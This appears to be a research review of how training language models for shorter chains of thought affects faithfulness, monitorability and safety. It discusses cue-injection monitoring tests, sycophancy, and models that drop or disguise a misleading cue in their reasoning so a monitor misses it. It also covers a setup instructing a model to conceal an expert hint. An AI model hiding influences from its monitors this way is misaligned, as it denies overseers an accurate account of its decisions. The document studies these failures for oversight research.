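$$r = \mathbb{1}[\text{the first } L \text{ tokens of } y \text{ give the correct answer}]$$

The limit was 3,000 or 4,000 tokens, depending on the model. A correct response of 500 tokens gets no more reward than one of 2,900, so there is no incentive to shorten responses that already fit the limit.

L1 puts a target length $b$ in the prompt and penalises any departure from it:

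$$r = \mathbb{1}[y \text{ is correct}] - \alpha\,\big|\,b - |y|\,\big|$$

The constant $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. A response 200 tokens under the target gets the same penalty as one 200 tokens over. After training, the researchers tested each model with targets of 512, 1,000 and 3,000 tokens.

The group length penalty (GLP) compares each response with the model's other attempts at the same problem, the shortest of which has $n_{\min}$ tokens and the longest $n_{\max}$:

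$$r = \mathbb{1}[y \text{ is correct}] + \beta\,\ell, \qquad \lambda = 0.5 - \frac{|y| - n_{\min}}{n_{\max} - n_{\min}}$$

For a correct response, $\ell$ equals $\lambda$. If three correct attempts have 400, 800 and 1,200 tokens, their values of $\ell$ are 0.5, 0 and −0.5. For a wrong response, $\ell$ is the lower of $\lambda$ and zero, so a wrong answer never gets a bonus for being short. The pressure to be shorter continues even when every attempt is already brief, because the shortest correct one gets the highest $\ell$.

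The researchers applied these methods to three open models, Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Olmo3-7B, using 2,223 competition mathematics problems. Counting L1's three targets separately, there were five settings per model and fifteen in all. None of the rewards depends on the content of the reasoning, apart from its final answer.

### Predicting answers from shorter reasoning

Lewis-Lim and colleagues measured faithfulness with the seven prediction tasks from Mayne and colleagues' study. Three other language models predicted each model's answers to related questions, with and without seeing its chain of thought. The table gives the normalized simulatability gain, which is the share of the possible improvement in prediction that the chain of thought produced.

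| Training | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B | Olmo3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.8% | 32.7% | 38.4% |
| ThinkPrune | 29.6% | 29.0% | 38.5% |
| GLP | 33.1% | 23.0% | 29.7% |
| L1, 512 tokens | 30.6% | 24.6% | 21.5% |
| L1, 1,000 tokens | 26.4% | 24.3% | 21.3% |
| L1, 3,000 tokens | 25.3% | 26.4% | 20.3% |

The gain fell significantly in 11 of the 15 settings. All five settings reduced it for Qwen3-4B, and L1 roughly halved it for Olmo3-7B while shortening the reasoning by about 70%. But ThinkPrune cut Qwen3-8B's reasoning by 42% without reducing the gain, and GLP cut it by 65% while the gain rose by 3 points. The original chains of thought must have contained a lot of text that observers didn't need.

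Length alone doesn't explain which settings did badly. With GLP, Qwen3-8B wrote chains of about 350 tokens, and its gain rose. Olmo3-7B with the 3,000-token target wrote chains nearly three times as long as those, and its gain fell by 18 points.

The consistency of a model's answers explains the change in simulatability gain better than length does. If a model gives answer A to a question 60% of the time, nobody can predict its answer correctly more than 60% of the time, however good the explanation is. Lewis-Lim and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question and measured how many matched the most common one. Across the fifteen settings, the change in consistency correlated with the change in simulatability gain at 0.87, compared with 0.46 for the change in length. In eight of the eleven settings where the gain fell, more than half of the loss came from the lower limit that inconsistent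 answers put on prediction.

Before L1 training, Olmo3-7B answered "yes" on a diabetes prediction task for every patient whose glucose was in the diabetic range and "no" for 99% of the others, and it named glucose as the deciding factor in its reasoning. After L1 training with a target of 1,000 tokens, it answered "yes" in 91% of samples for patients in the diabetic range, about half for prediabetic patients and a quarter for those with normal glucose. The model still treated prediabetic glucose as the main risk in its reasoning, but its answers no longer followed that reasoning reliably. The simulatability gain on this task fell from 76.7% to 11.8%. On some other tasks, the same kind of training made answers more consistent, and the gain rose by 10 to 20 points.

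Lewis-Lim and colleagues conclude that training lowers faithfulness mainly by making models less predictable, not by removing information from the text. The evidence is good, though the correlation of 0.87 is partly built into the measure, because inconsistent answers lower the highest possible score. Shorter reasoning could still be a cause, since a model that reasons less before answering may be less consistent as a result. A chain of thought could also describe one run of the model accurately but be a poor guide to future answers, because the next run on the same question might go differently.

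The text itself also got worse for cases where the related question led the model to change its answer. In these cases, reading the original models' reasoning lowered the observers' accuracy by 2 to 3 points, and reading the trained models' reasoning lowered it by a further 3 to 8 points in 10 of the 15 settings. These cases matter most to someone like the loan applicant, who wants to know what would change the decision.

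Full-length reasoning can mislead in the same way. Olmo3-7B, before any training for brevity, judged two patients who differed only in genetic risk. It answered "no" for the first, whose risk was low, and "yes" for the second, whose risk was medium. In its long reasoning about the first patient, the model discounted genetic risk and based its answer on glucose. All three observers correctly predicted "yes" for the second patient without this reasoning, but wrongly predicted "no" after reading it.

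### Detecting a hidden influence

Someone who oversees a model may only want to know whether something improper influenced a particular answer, and may not need to predict its other answers. Monitorability is how well an outside reader of the chain of thought, usually another language model, can detect a given property of the model's behaviour. Lewis-Lim and colleagues measured this by adding a cue to the input to push the model towards a particular answer, then asking a monitor that saw the model's reasoning whether the cue had influenced the answer.

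The score has to allow for models that would have given the same answer without the cue. Suppose the cue raises the share of responses with the suggested answer from 20% to 50%. At least 30 of every 50 such responses, or 60%, are then due to the cue, so a monitor that flags 60% of them gets full marks for detection. One that flags 45% gets 0.75. The researchers multiply this figure by a second one for avoiding false alarms:

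$$\text{score} = \text{detection} \times \sqrt{s_0 \, s_1}$$

$s_0$ is the share of responses without the cue that the monitor correctly leaves unflagged, and $s_1$ is the same share for responses where the model saw the cue but gave another answer. If both are 90%, the monitor in this example scores 0.75 × 0.9, or about 0.68. A monitor that flags everything or nothing scores zero.

The first test concerned sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The model gave advice on questions such as whether clean-energy tax credits are sound policy. The input revealed the user's opinions through a short profile or material such as emails and browsing history. No trained model scored more than 0.08 below its original version, although some chains of thought were 70% shorter. Even the shortest began by summarising the user's profile and relating the answer to it, as in "Since Greg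 is left leaning, he might emphasize the negative aspects". A model can admit this kind of influence in one sentence, so even a much shorter chain of thought can include the admission.

The second test used 150 multiple-choice medical questions with a misleading sentence added, such as "Most of your colleagues believe that A is the correct answer". The scores of most trained models fell by 0.1 or less. But with L1's 512-token target, all three models' scores fell by more than 0.2, with Qwen3-4B's going from 0.87 to 0.62.

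How hard the reasoning was to monitor depended more on how much it had been shortened than on its final length. Olmo3-7B with the 512-token target wrote longer chains than Qwen3-8B with ThinkPrune, but scored 0.49, compared with 0.83 for Qwen3-8B.

Sometimes the influence disappeared from the text because the model stopped mentioning the cue. Among Qwen3-8B's responses that gave the suggested answer, the monitor judged that the reasoning ignored the cue in 6% of cases before training and 40% after training with the 512-token target. In one question, a teenager taking two psychiatric drugs develops a high fever and rigid muscles after surgery. The correct treatment is dantrolene, but the cue was a statement that doctors most often choose cyproheptadine. Both versions of the model chose cyproheptadine. The original model gave the cue as its reason, while the model trained to shorten its reasoning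 gave clinical reasons instead.

In other cases, the model mentioned the cue but recast it as agreement with a clinical argument. One of Qwen3-4B's shortened chains contains the line "Colleagues correctly identify osteosarcoma (C) as the adverse effect". A reader would think the model had worked out the answer and then noted that others agreed. Such cases rose from 11% to 37% of the responses with the suggested answer.

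These recast cases count as failures partly because of the scoring rules. The researchers told the monitor to give a separate verdict when the reasoning used the cue only to check an answer already reached, and they didn't count that verdict as a detection. A more suspicious reader who saw the colleagues' opinion in the text could still test its influence by deleting it from the question and rerunning the model, but would have nothing to follow up if the text left the cue out.

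The tightest target also cut all three models' accuracy on a standard set of mathematics problems from about 90% to below 70%. GLP, by contrast, shortened Qwen3-8B's reasoning on those problems from 4,406 tokens to 855 and lowered its accuracy by one percentage point. L1 may therefore reduce monitorability partly by forcing models to answer before they have finished working, and not just by leaving too little room to mention the cue.

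### Why other studies disagree

Kaufmann and colleagues (2026) predicted that length penalties would make reasoning harder to monitor. Lewis-Lim and colleagues report that Kaufmann's team confirmed this in toy tasks, using a penalty on reasoning above a fixed length. They also report that MacDermott and colleagues (2025) penalised the number of words and found no consistent effect on monitorability. Some of the models in MacDermott's study learned to reason in Chinese, presumably because the word count relied on spaces, which Chinese text rarely uses.

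These results can all be correct, because the studies differ in the penalty, the task and the measure. A penalty may affect every response, as GLP does, or only the longest ones. The tasks differ in how many tokens an honest account needs. One sentence can disclose that a model is deferring to a user, but a full account of a diagnosis may take thousands of tokens. A toy task makes it easier to isolate the effect of a penalty but provides little evidence of how often the same pressure would hide something in ordinary use. Kaufmann and colleagues and MacDermott and colleagues measured only monitorability, so they couldn't have found the loss of predictability that Lewis-Lim and colleagues report.

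*Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models still behave well after their reasoning is shortened. It compared several methods on Qwen3-8B, including TokenSkip, which removes less important tokens from the reasoning, and DPO, which trains the model on pairs of answers in which the shorter one is also the better one. The first column of the table gives the average length of the reasoning on harmful requests. Higher is better in the second and fourth columns, and lower is better in the third.

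| Method | Tokens | Safe responses to harmful requests | Harmful multi-step tasks completed | Recognises unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 682 | 68.8% | 55.5% | 75.8% |
| L1 | 553 | 58.8% | 61.7% | 79.0% |
| Instruction to "Be concise" | 880 | 63.0% | 52.0% | 73.4% |
| TokenSkip | 500 | 65.3% | 54.3% | 75.0% |
| DPO | 648 | 65.0% | 55.4% | 75.0% |

L1 reduced safe responses by 10 percentage points, although it shortened the reasoning by only 19%. TokenSkip shortened the reasoning more but reduced safe responses less. The instruction to be concise lengthened the reasoning on these requests, and safe responses still fell by almost 6 points. For another model with 8 billion parameters, one way of merging it with a second model cut the reasoning by 84%, while safe responses rose from 71.5% to 75.2%. Zeng and colleagues reasonably conclude that the harm depends on how developers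 shorten the reasoning, not on length alone.

The study suggests two mechanisms but tests neither. Training for brevity may overwrite what the model learned in its safety training, or it may remove reasoning about possible harm. If the first is right, a model could become less safe while its chain of thought still described its decisions accurately. So the study supports rechecking a model's behaviour after training it for brevity, but it isn't evidence that shorter reasoning is less faithful.

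The most detailed results on faithfulness and monitorability come from models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, trained on mathematics and tested on short questions. Developers often worry more about long tasks in which a model uses tools and might pursue a hidden aim. Lewis-Lim and colleagues considered a benchmark of such tasks, but in preliminary trials even models with 32 billion parameters couldn't complete them reliably enough to evaluate. Larger models might keep more of the important information when they shorten their reasoning, or be better at presenting a cue as an independent argument.

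### Faithfulness and monitorability need separate evidence

Simulatability and monitorability changed independently in Lewis-Lim and colleagues' results. With the 512-token target, Qwen3-8B's reasoning was as useful as before for predicting its answers, but a monitor became much worse at detecting misleading medical cues. With L1, Olmo3-7B's reasoning became much less useful for predicting its other answers but still revealed sycophancy. A developer who ran only one of the tests on either model could have approved the shortened reasoning for a purpose it no longer served.

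In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) argue for testing faithfulness and monitorability separately, partly because a monitor can fail even when it has all the information it needs. They asked a jury of three language models to judge another model's analyses of security flaws in computer code. The jury saw the code, the reasoning, the final answer and a reference answer. Its verdicts were right 42% of the time, while labelling every analysis "correct" would have been right 53% of the time. In one case, the jury unanimously accepted a coherent but false argument that hidden characters in a text would cause a memory error. Two human experts who labelled the analyses agreed moderately with each other but only slightly with the jury.

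The reasoning in this experiment may have been faithful, and the jury's failure can't show that it wasn't. Li and colleagues found a direction in the model's internal activity associated with identifying a flaw. Removing it changed the verdict in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 when random directions were removed. This is modest evidence that the stated step played some part in the computation.

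A monitor can also succeed without any information from the reasoning. In the second experiment, questions included a false claim that an expert endorsed a particular wrong answer. A monitor correctly identified whether the claim had changed the model's answer in all 22 test cases. But a simple rule based only on the final answer did equally well, because every influenced response gave the endorsed answer and every other response gave the correct one. Seven attempts to locate the influence inside the network failed, so the researchers couldn't check whether the reasoning described it correctly.

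They propose that anyone who makes a claim about overseeing a model through its reasoning should list each step the claim depends on, and say whether the evidence supports it, fails to support it, or whether it is an assumption. For a shortened chain of thought, the steps would include the links from the model's computation to the text and from the text to the monitor's verdict. The results from Qwen3-8B would then support using its 512-token reasoning to help predict related answers, but not to screen for misleading advice.

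Efficiency also needs its own measurement. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) scores it separately from faithfulness and trains models for each. Training for efficiency substantially reduced redundant reasoning and the number of tokens, while training for faithfulness brought only modest improvements. Removing wasted text is apparently easier than making the remaining text more faithful.

Shorter reasoning can still help a monitor. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) cites evidence that wordy reasoning is harder for weaker models to oversee and takes humans more effort to read. Developers may want a cheap, weak model to monitor an expensive, strong one, and a monitor can miss the crucial sentence in a chain of thought that is longer than necessary.

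Instead of retraining a model to write more readable reasoning, developers can give the monitor a summary. This avoids any risk to the model's consistency or safety, but, as Li and colleagues point out, the summary may leave out hesitations, changes of direction and corrections that a monitor would need, or make the reasoning seem more coherent than it was. Because the original text still exists, developers can compare how well a monitor does with each version. They can't do this with a retrained model, which writes only the more readable version.

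## Long reasoning whose later steps change nothing

A long chain of thought can mislead its reader too. A model may settle on an answer after a few lines and then write pages of checking and reconsidering that don't affect it. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) call this performative reasoning. Someone who reads the whole chain will probably think the answer depended on all of it. Cutting the steps that had no effect corrects this mistake, but they are hard to identify just by reading, and the remaining text may still leave out why the model settled on its answer.

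### Finding when a model settles on its answer

The simplest way to find when a model's answer stops changing is to force an early answer after every step. Researchers cut the chain at that step, add the marker that normally ends the reasoning and a phrase such as "Therefore, the final answer is", and record the model's reply. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (Datta, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that Qwen3-4B changed its answer during the chain in only 32% of queries. The model wrote another 760 tokens on average after the last change.

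The low figure comes partly from the choice of tasks. The answer almost never changed on one of the four tasks, picking a suitable software tool, but it changed in about half of the chains on multiple-choice questions. Forced answers also switched briefly to another answer and back about three times per chain on multiple-choice and numerical questions, so Datta and colleagues filtered out changes that didn't last for several steps. The method assumes that the model has already settled on the answer it gives when forced, but the added phrase may push it into an answer it would later have revised.

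Probes avoid this interruption. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict the model's final answer from its internal activity partway through a chain. They assume that if the probe can find an answer in the activity, the model has settled on it. But the activity might contain only a first guess, or information that the model isn't using.

Researchers can also resample by letting the model continue from the same point many times and counting how often it reaches its original answer. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) used 50 continuations per step. This takes a lot of compute, and the results are still noisy. In the worst case, comparing results before and after a single step reliably detects only changes of at least about 28 percentage points, so they pooled results across stretches of neighbouring steps.

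Resampling measures how often a model will reach the right answer, which is slightly different from whether it already knows the answer. A model that reliably adds long columns of figures will reach the right total in nearly every continuation, even from the first line, when it couldn't yet state the total. When Du and colleagues turned on a small model's longer reasoning mode, the share of responses that were, at every step, likely to end correctly rose from 24% to 61%. They conclude that the model had effectively solved these problems before it began to respond. But each continuation included the longer reasoning, so the model may still have needed it.

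### Easy and hard questions

Boppana and colleagues compared probes and forced answers with what the text itself revealed. To measure the latter, they gave another language model the chain up to a given step and had it judge whether the text had indicated a final answer. They tested two large open models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, on two sets of multiple-choice questions. The easier set, MMLU-Redux, mostly requires recalling facts, while GPQA-Diamond requires graduate-level work in biology, chemistry or physics.

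On the easier questions, probes and forced answers predicted the model's final answer well from the beginning of the chain, but the reader of the text couldn't until later. On the harder questions, all three began near chance and improved gradually. The table shows the difference in the rate of improvement along the chain between each of the first two methods and the reader. A value near zero means that both improved at about the same rate.

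| Model and questions | Probe against reader | Forced answer against reader |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, easier | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, harder | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, easier | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS, harder | 0.227 | 0.185 |

For DeepSeek-R1, the difference almost disappeared on hard questions, but for GPT-OSS it fell by only about half. The text can lag behind the model even when the value is near zero, because the score doesn't measure a constant lead. On the harder questions, the probes stayed somewhat ahead of the text.

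Two of DeepSeek-R1's chains illustrate the contrast. The first was about the meaning of the term "New World Order". A probe predicted the eventual answer with over 90% confidence from the first step, and its confidence didn't change while the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. The second was about the output of a line of Python 3 code. The probe first predicted the answer that fits Python 2, reaching 90% confidence. At step 38, the model noted a difference between the two versions, and both the text and the probe's prediction changed to another answer.

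Second thoughts in the text helped somewhat to identify performative chains. On the easier questions, the probe was at least 90% confident throughout 215 of 522 chains. These chains contained about 20 reconsiderations, sudden realisations or reversals per 1,000 steps, compared with 45 in the others. Boppana and colleagues say such turns occur almost exclusively in chains where the probe's confidence shifts a lot, but a twofold difference is too small to support that claim.

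Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested the effect of difficulty by planting errors in reasoning chains that had led Gemma-2-9B to a correct answer. They corrupted one step, deleted everything after it and let the model continue. The model then gave a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases for grade-school mathematics, 22.3% for general knowledge and 40.9% for hard reasoning problems. The planted errors were numerical in the mathematics problems and verbal in the other two sets, but this doesn't explain the pattern, because numerical errors planted in harder multi-step sums led to a wrong answer 64.5% of the time.

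So the written steps seem to matter more to the answer when a task is hard for the model. Jia and Mu distinguish this from faithfulness, since a step can constrain the text that follows without describing the model's internal computation. If a model's answer stays the same after an error is planted in a step, the model may still have relied on the original step and recalculated when it met the wrong one.

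*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict this pattern. The study checked at each step whether the correct answer was already prominent in the model's internal activity and whether it had appeared in the text. Across nine models and seven sets of problems, the two checks agreed on 61.9% of steps. In 58% of the mismatches, the internal signal had stabilised while the model kept writing. Agreement tended to be lower on tasks where writing out the reasoning improved accuracy most, which is where we would expect the text to matter.

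The conflict may come from the measure, which counts the text as having reached the answer as soon as the answer appears, even if the model has only mentioned it as a possibility. A model that names the right option early but takes many more steps to settle on it would count as mismatched at all of those steps, even if its text described the work accurately.

### The commitment boundary

*Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models on mathematics, logic and science problems. The researchers forced an answer after each sentence of a model's reasoning and recorded how confident the model was in that answer. Confidence usually rose in one jump rather than gradually. For gpt-oss-20b on one set of mathematics problems, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest.

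Scalena and colleagues call the sentence with the largest rise in the answer's probability the commitment boundary. Gemma 4 often reached it after 13% to 23% of its tokens, and gpt-oss-20b after 43% to 68%. After that, the probability stayed high, although the models often kept hedging and rechecking. The boundary's position depended more on the model than on the task's difficulty, unlike in Boppana and colleagues' results. The difference may be because Scalena and colleagues excluded questions that the model could answer correctly without reasoning, which are the most likely to produce performative chains.

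To test the two sides of the boundary, the researchers changed some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's chains by up to 5. In one version they kept only the text up to the boundary and changed numbers in it. In the other they kept the whole chain and changed only the numbers after the boundary.

| Numbers changed | Same answer, changes before the boundary | Same answer, changes after it |
|---|---|---|
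| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The earlier text clearly mattered more, though the comparison isn't quite even, because the first version left the model no later text in which to correct the errors. The later steps still had some effect, since corrupting half of their numbers changed the answer in 28% of runs. Later steps can therefore change the answer when they are wrong, even though they don't change it when they are correct.

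Forcing an answer after every sentence takes too much compute for everyday use, so Scalena and colleagues trained probes to detect the boundary as the model writes. They report that stopping there can shorten chains by up to 55% with a negligible effect on performance. Their detailed accuracy results are less favourable. On the kind of mathematics problem used to train the probe, stopping at the first signal saved 39% of the tokens but kept only 89% of the full chain's accuracy. Waiting for five signals in a row saved 26% and kept 98% of the accuracy. On logic puzzles, stopping early saved only 6% of the tokens, and accuracy fell from 97% to 86%.

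A model can also be highly confident in an answer before making a real correction. In the Python example, stopping the chain at 90% confidence would have produced the answer that DeepSeek-R1 later rejected.

### Whether the cut chain is a better explanation

A chain that stops at the boundary, where the model settles on its answer, is more faithful than the full chain in one respect, because it no longer suggests that the later checks decided the answer. But the boundary doesn't show why the model settled on that answer, so a chain that stops there can still misdescribe the computation that produced it. Parekh and Goyal (2026) treat when a model settles and why as separate questions in *Drop the Act*, where they found that a length penalty made chains shorter but, if anything, more performative.

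An experiment by Du and colleagues shows how little a shortened chain of reasoning might explain. They gave Qwen3-1.7B 100 online posts in which someone asks whether they were in the wrong, choosing posts where other users clearly agreed that the poster was. The model disagreed with those users in 37% of cases. When the researchers added that an expert thought the poster was not in the wrong, it disagreed in 95%.

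Without the expert's opinion, 58% of the chains had at least one step that made a lasting change of more than 10 percentage points to the probability of the final answer, compared with only 15% when the opinion was included. In many of the remaining chains, the answer was probably fixed before the model wrote anything. Cutting all the text that had no effect on the answer from such a chain would leave no reasoning, and the reader would have to look for the cause of the answer in the question.

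The best objection to cutting steps that don't affect the answer is that they can still inform an overseer. The full chain might mention the expert's opinion in a step that changes nothing, and a monitor might need that mention. Frequent second thoughts can be a sign that a model is unsure, as they were for DeepSeek-R1. Scalena and colleagues warn against treating the later text as useless. They measured only its effect on a forced answer, and it may help the model calibrate its confidence or respond to follow-up questions.

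Text written after the model has settled on an answer can also contain invented justifications, so keeping it can mislead readers. An overseer could keep the full chain and mark where the model settled, which would preserve any disclosures and warn readers that later steps probably didn't decide the answer.

### Telling which steps matter

To shorten a chain in any other way, someone has to decide which steps to keep. Du and colleagues define a step's importance as the change it makes to the probability of the model's final answer:

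$$\text{importance of step } t = P(\text{answer} \mid \text{steps } 1 \text{ to } t) - P(\text{answer} \mid \text{steps } 1 \text{ to } t-1)$$

They estimate both probabilities by resampling. If 26 of 50 continuations from just before a step reach the final answer, and 47 of 50 from just after it do, the step's importance is 0.94 − 0.52 = 0.42.

One step in a long solution to a competition geometry problem raised the probability of the final answer from about 52% to 94%. The step began "Alternatively, maybe my error is in the coordinate assignment for point A", and in it the model found a sign error in that point's position. Eighty-five steps earlier, the model had written "Alternatively, maybe I made an error in the problem setup" and said that it would check again, but that step had no effect on the probability. A reader might suspect that the later check mattered because it is more specific,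 but a specific check can also find nothing.

Fewer than 2% of steps changed the probability by more than 0.1 in chains from Qwen3-1.7B with its longer reasoning mode off. Nearly every chain on the hardest competition problems had at least one such step, while chains on easier problems more often had none.

The researchers then asked four language models, the largest with 32 billion parameters, to rate the importance of each step from the text, and scored the ratings by how well they ranked the steps that mattered above the rest. Random ratings would score about 0.02. Because resampling only estimates importance, even a perfect judge would score only about 0.6. The best judge scored 0.065 on one group of problems and 0.080 on another, roughly a ninth and a sixth of the achievable score.

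Training models for this task helped mainly with chains that ended in a wrong answer, where scores rose to about 0.3. This may be partly because the step that matters in those chains is often easy to spot, since it states the answer. For chains that ended correctly, the trained models scored at most 0.10 on problems similar to those in their training. Only 8% to 16% of the steps they rated in the top 0.5% for importance there had mattered.

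A reader or summariser who keeps the steps that look relevant may therefore keep the wrong ones. A summary of the geometry solution could easily keep the empty self-check and drop the one that found the sign error. This is an inference from the results, because Du and colleagues tested neither summaries nor human readers. Stronger judges might do better, since larger untrained judges scored higher. But size made little difference among the trained models, which suggests the text itself contains little information about which steps matter.

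Importance in this sense also isn't enough to decide what a summary should keep. Suppose a model is evaluating a long logical expression and would reach the right answer from any point in its reasoning. The step that evaluates one half of the expression has zero importance, because the model would almost certainly have worked that half out anyway, but the answer still follows from it. A summary that kept only the important steps would show where the outcome was in doubt but leave out much of the argument.

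### Separating faithfulness from efficiency

*Reasoning in Two Dimensions* compares what an argument logically needs with what the model depends on when writing it. A language model first reads a finished chain and records which earlier steps each step needs in order to follow. The researchers then measure how the original model's predictions for a step change when it sees all the earlier steps, only the needed ones, or none of them. Let $D_1$ be the change from losing the unneeded steps, and $D_2$ the further change from losing the needed ones as well. Then

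$$\text{unfaithfulness} = \frac{D_1}{D_1 + D_2}$$

If $D_1$ is 1 and $D_2$ is 4, the score is 0.2, so a fifth of the model's dependence on earlier steps goes beyond what the argument requires.

A reasoning step is efficient if it leads to the answer and inefficient if it leads to a dead end. It is faithful if it depends on the earlier steps it logically needs, and unfaithful if it depends on other earlier text. These properties can occur in any combination, so a step can be faithful even if it leads to a dead end.

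The length of a chain doesn't determine whether it is faithful. Suppose a model writes that the total is probably 40, then that there are 8 boxes of 5 pens, then that 8 × 5 = 40, and answers 40. The argument needs only the boxes and the multiplication. If the model copied the 40 from its opening guess, this short chain is unfaithful because the answer depends on text outside the argument. A longer chain might spend twenty steps on an algebraic method that fails and then solve the problem with geometry. Those twenty steps are inefficient, but the chain is faithful if every step depends only on the steps it follows from, because it then shows what the model depended on.

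To see whether the measure detects hidden influences, the researchers told a model that an expert had endorsed its original answer and instructed it not to mention the endorsement. The unfaithfulness score for the final answer rose on all three sets of questions, for example from 2.9% to 6.2% on one set of mathematics problems. The increases may be small because the score measures dependence on earlier steps, so it can detect a hint in the question only indirectly.

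Models tended to be less certain of answers with higher unfaithfulness scores, with correlations from 0.33 to 0.80 across models and datasets. This may be partly automatic, since extra text can't change the prediction much when a model is almost certain of its answer. Neither unfaithfulness nor inefficiency was consistently related to whether the answer was right, so a correct answer isn't good evidence that the chain behind it is faithful.

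The researchers also removed all the steps that didn't lead to the answer and had the models answer again. Accuracy changed by no more than half a percentage point in eight of ten combinations of model and dataset. But removing such steps can make an explanation less faithful. In the example with the pens, it would delete the opening guess, which isn't part of the argument. The reader would see a tidy multiplication without the only visible sign of where the 40 came from.
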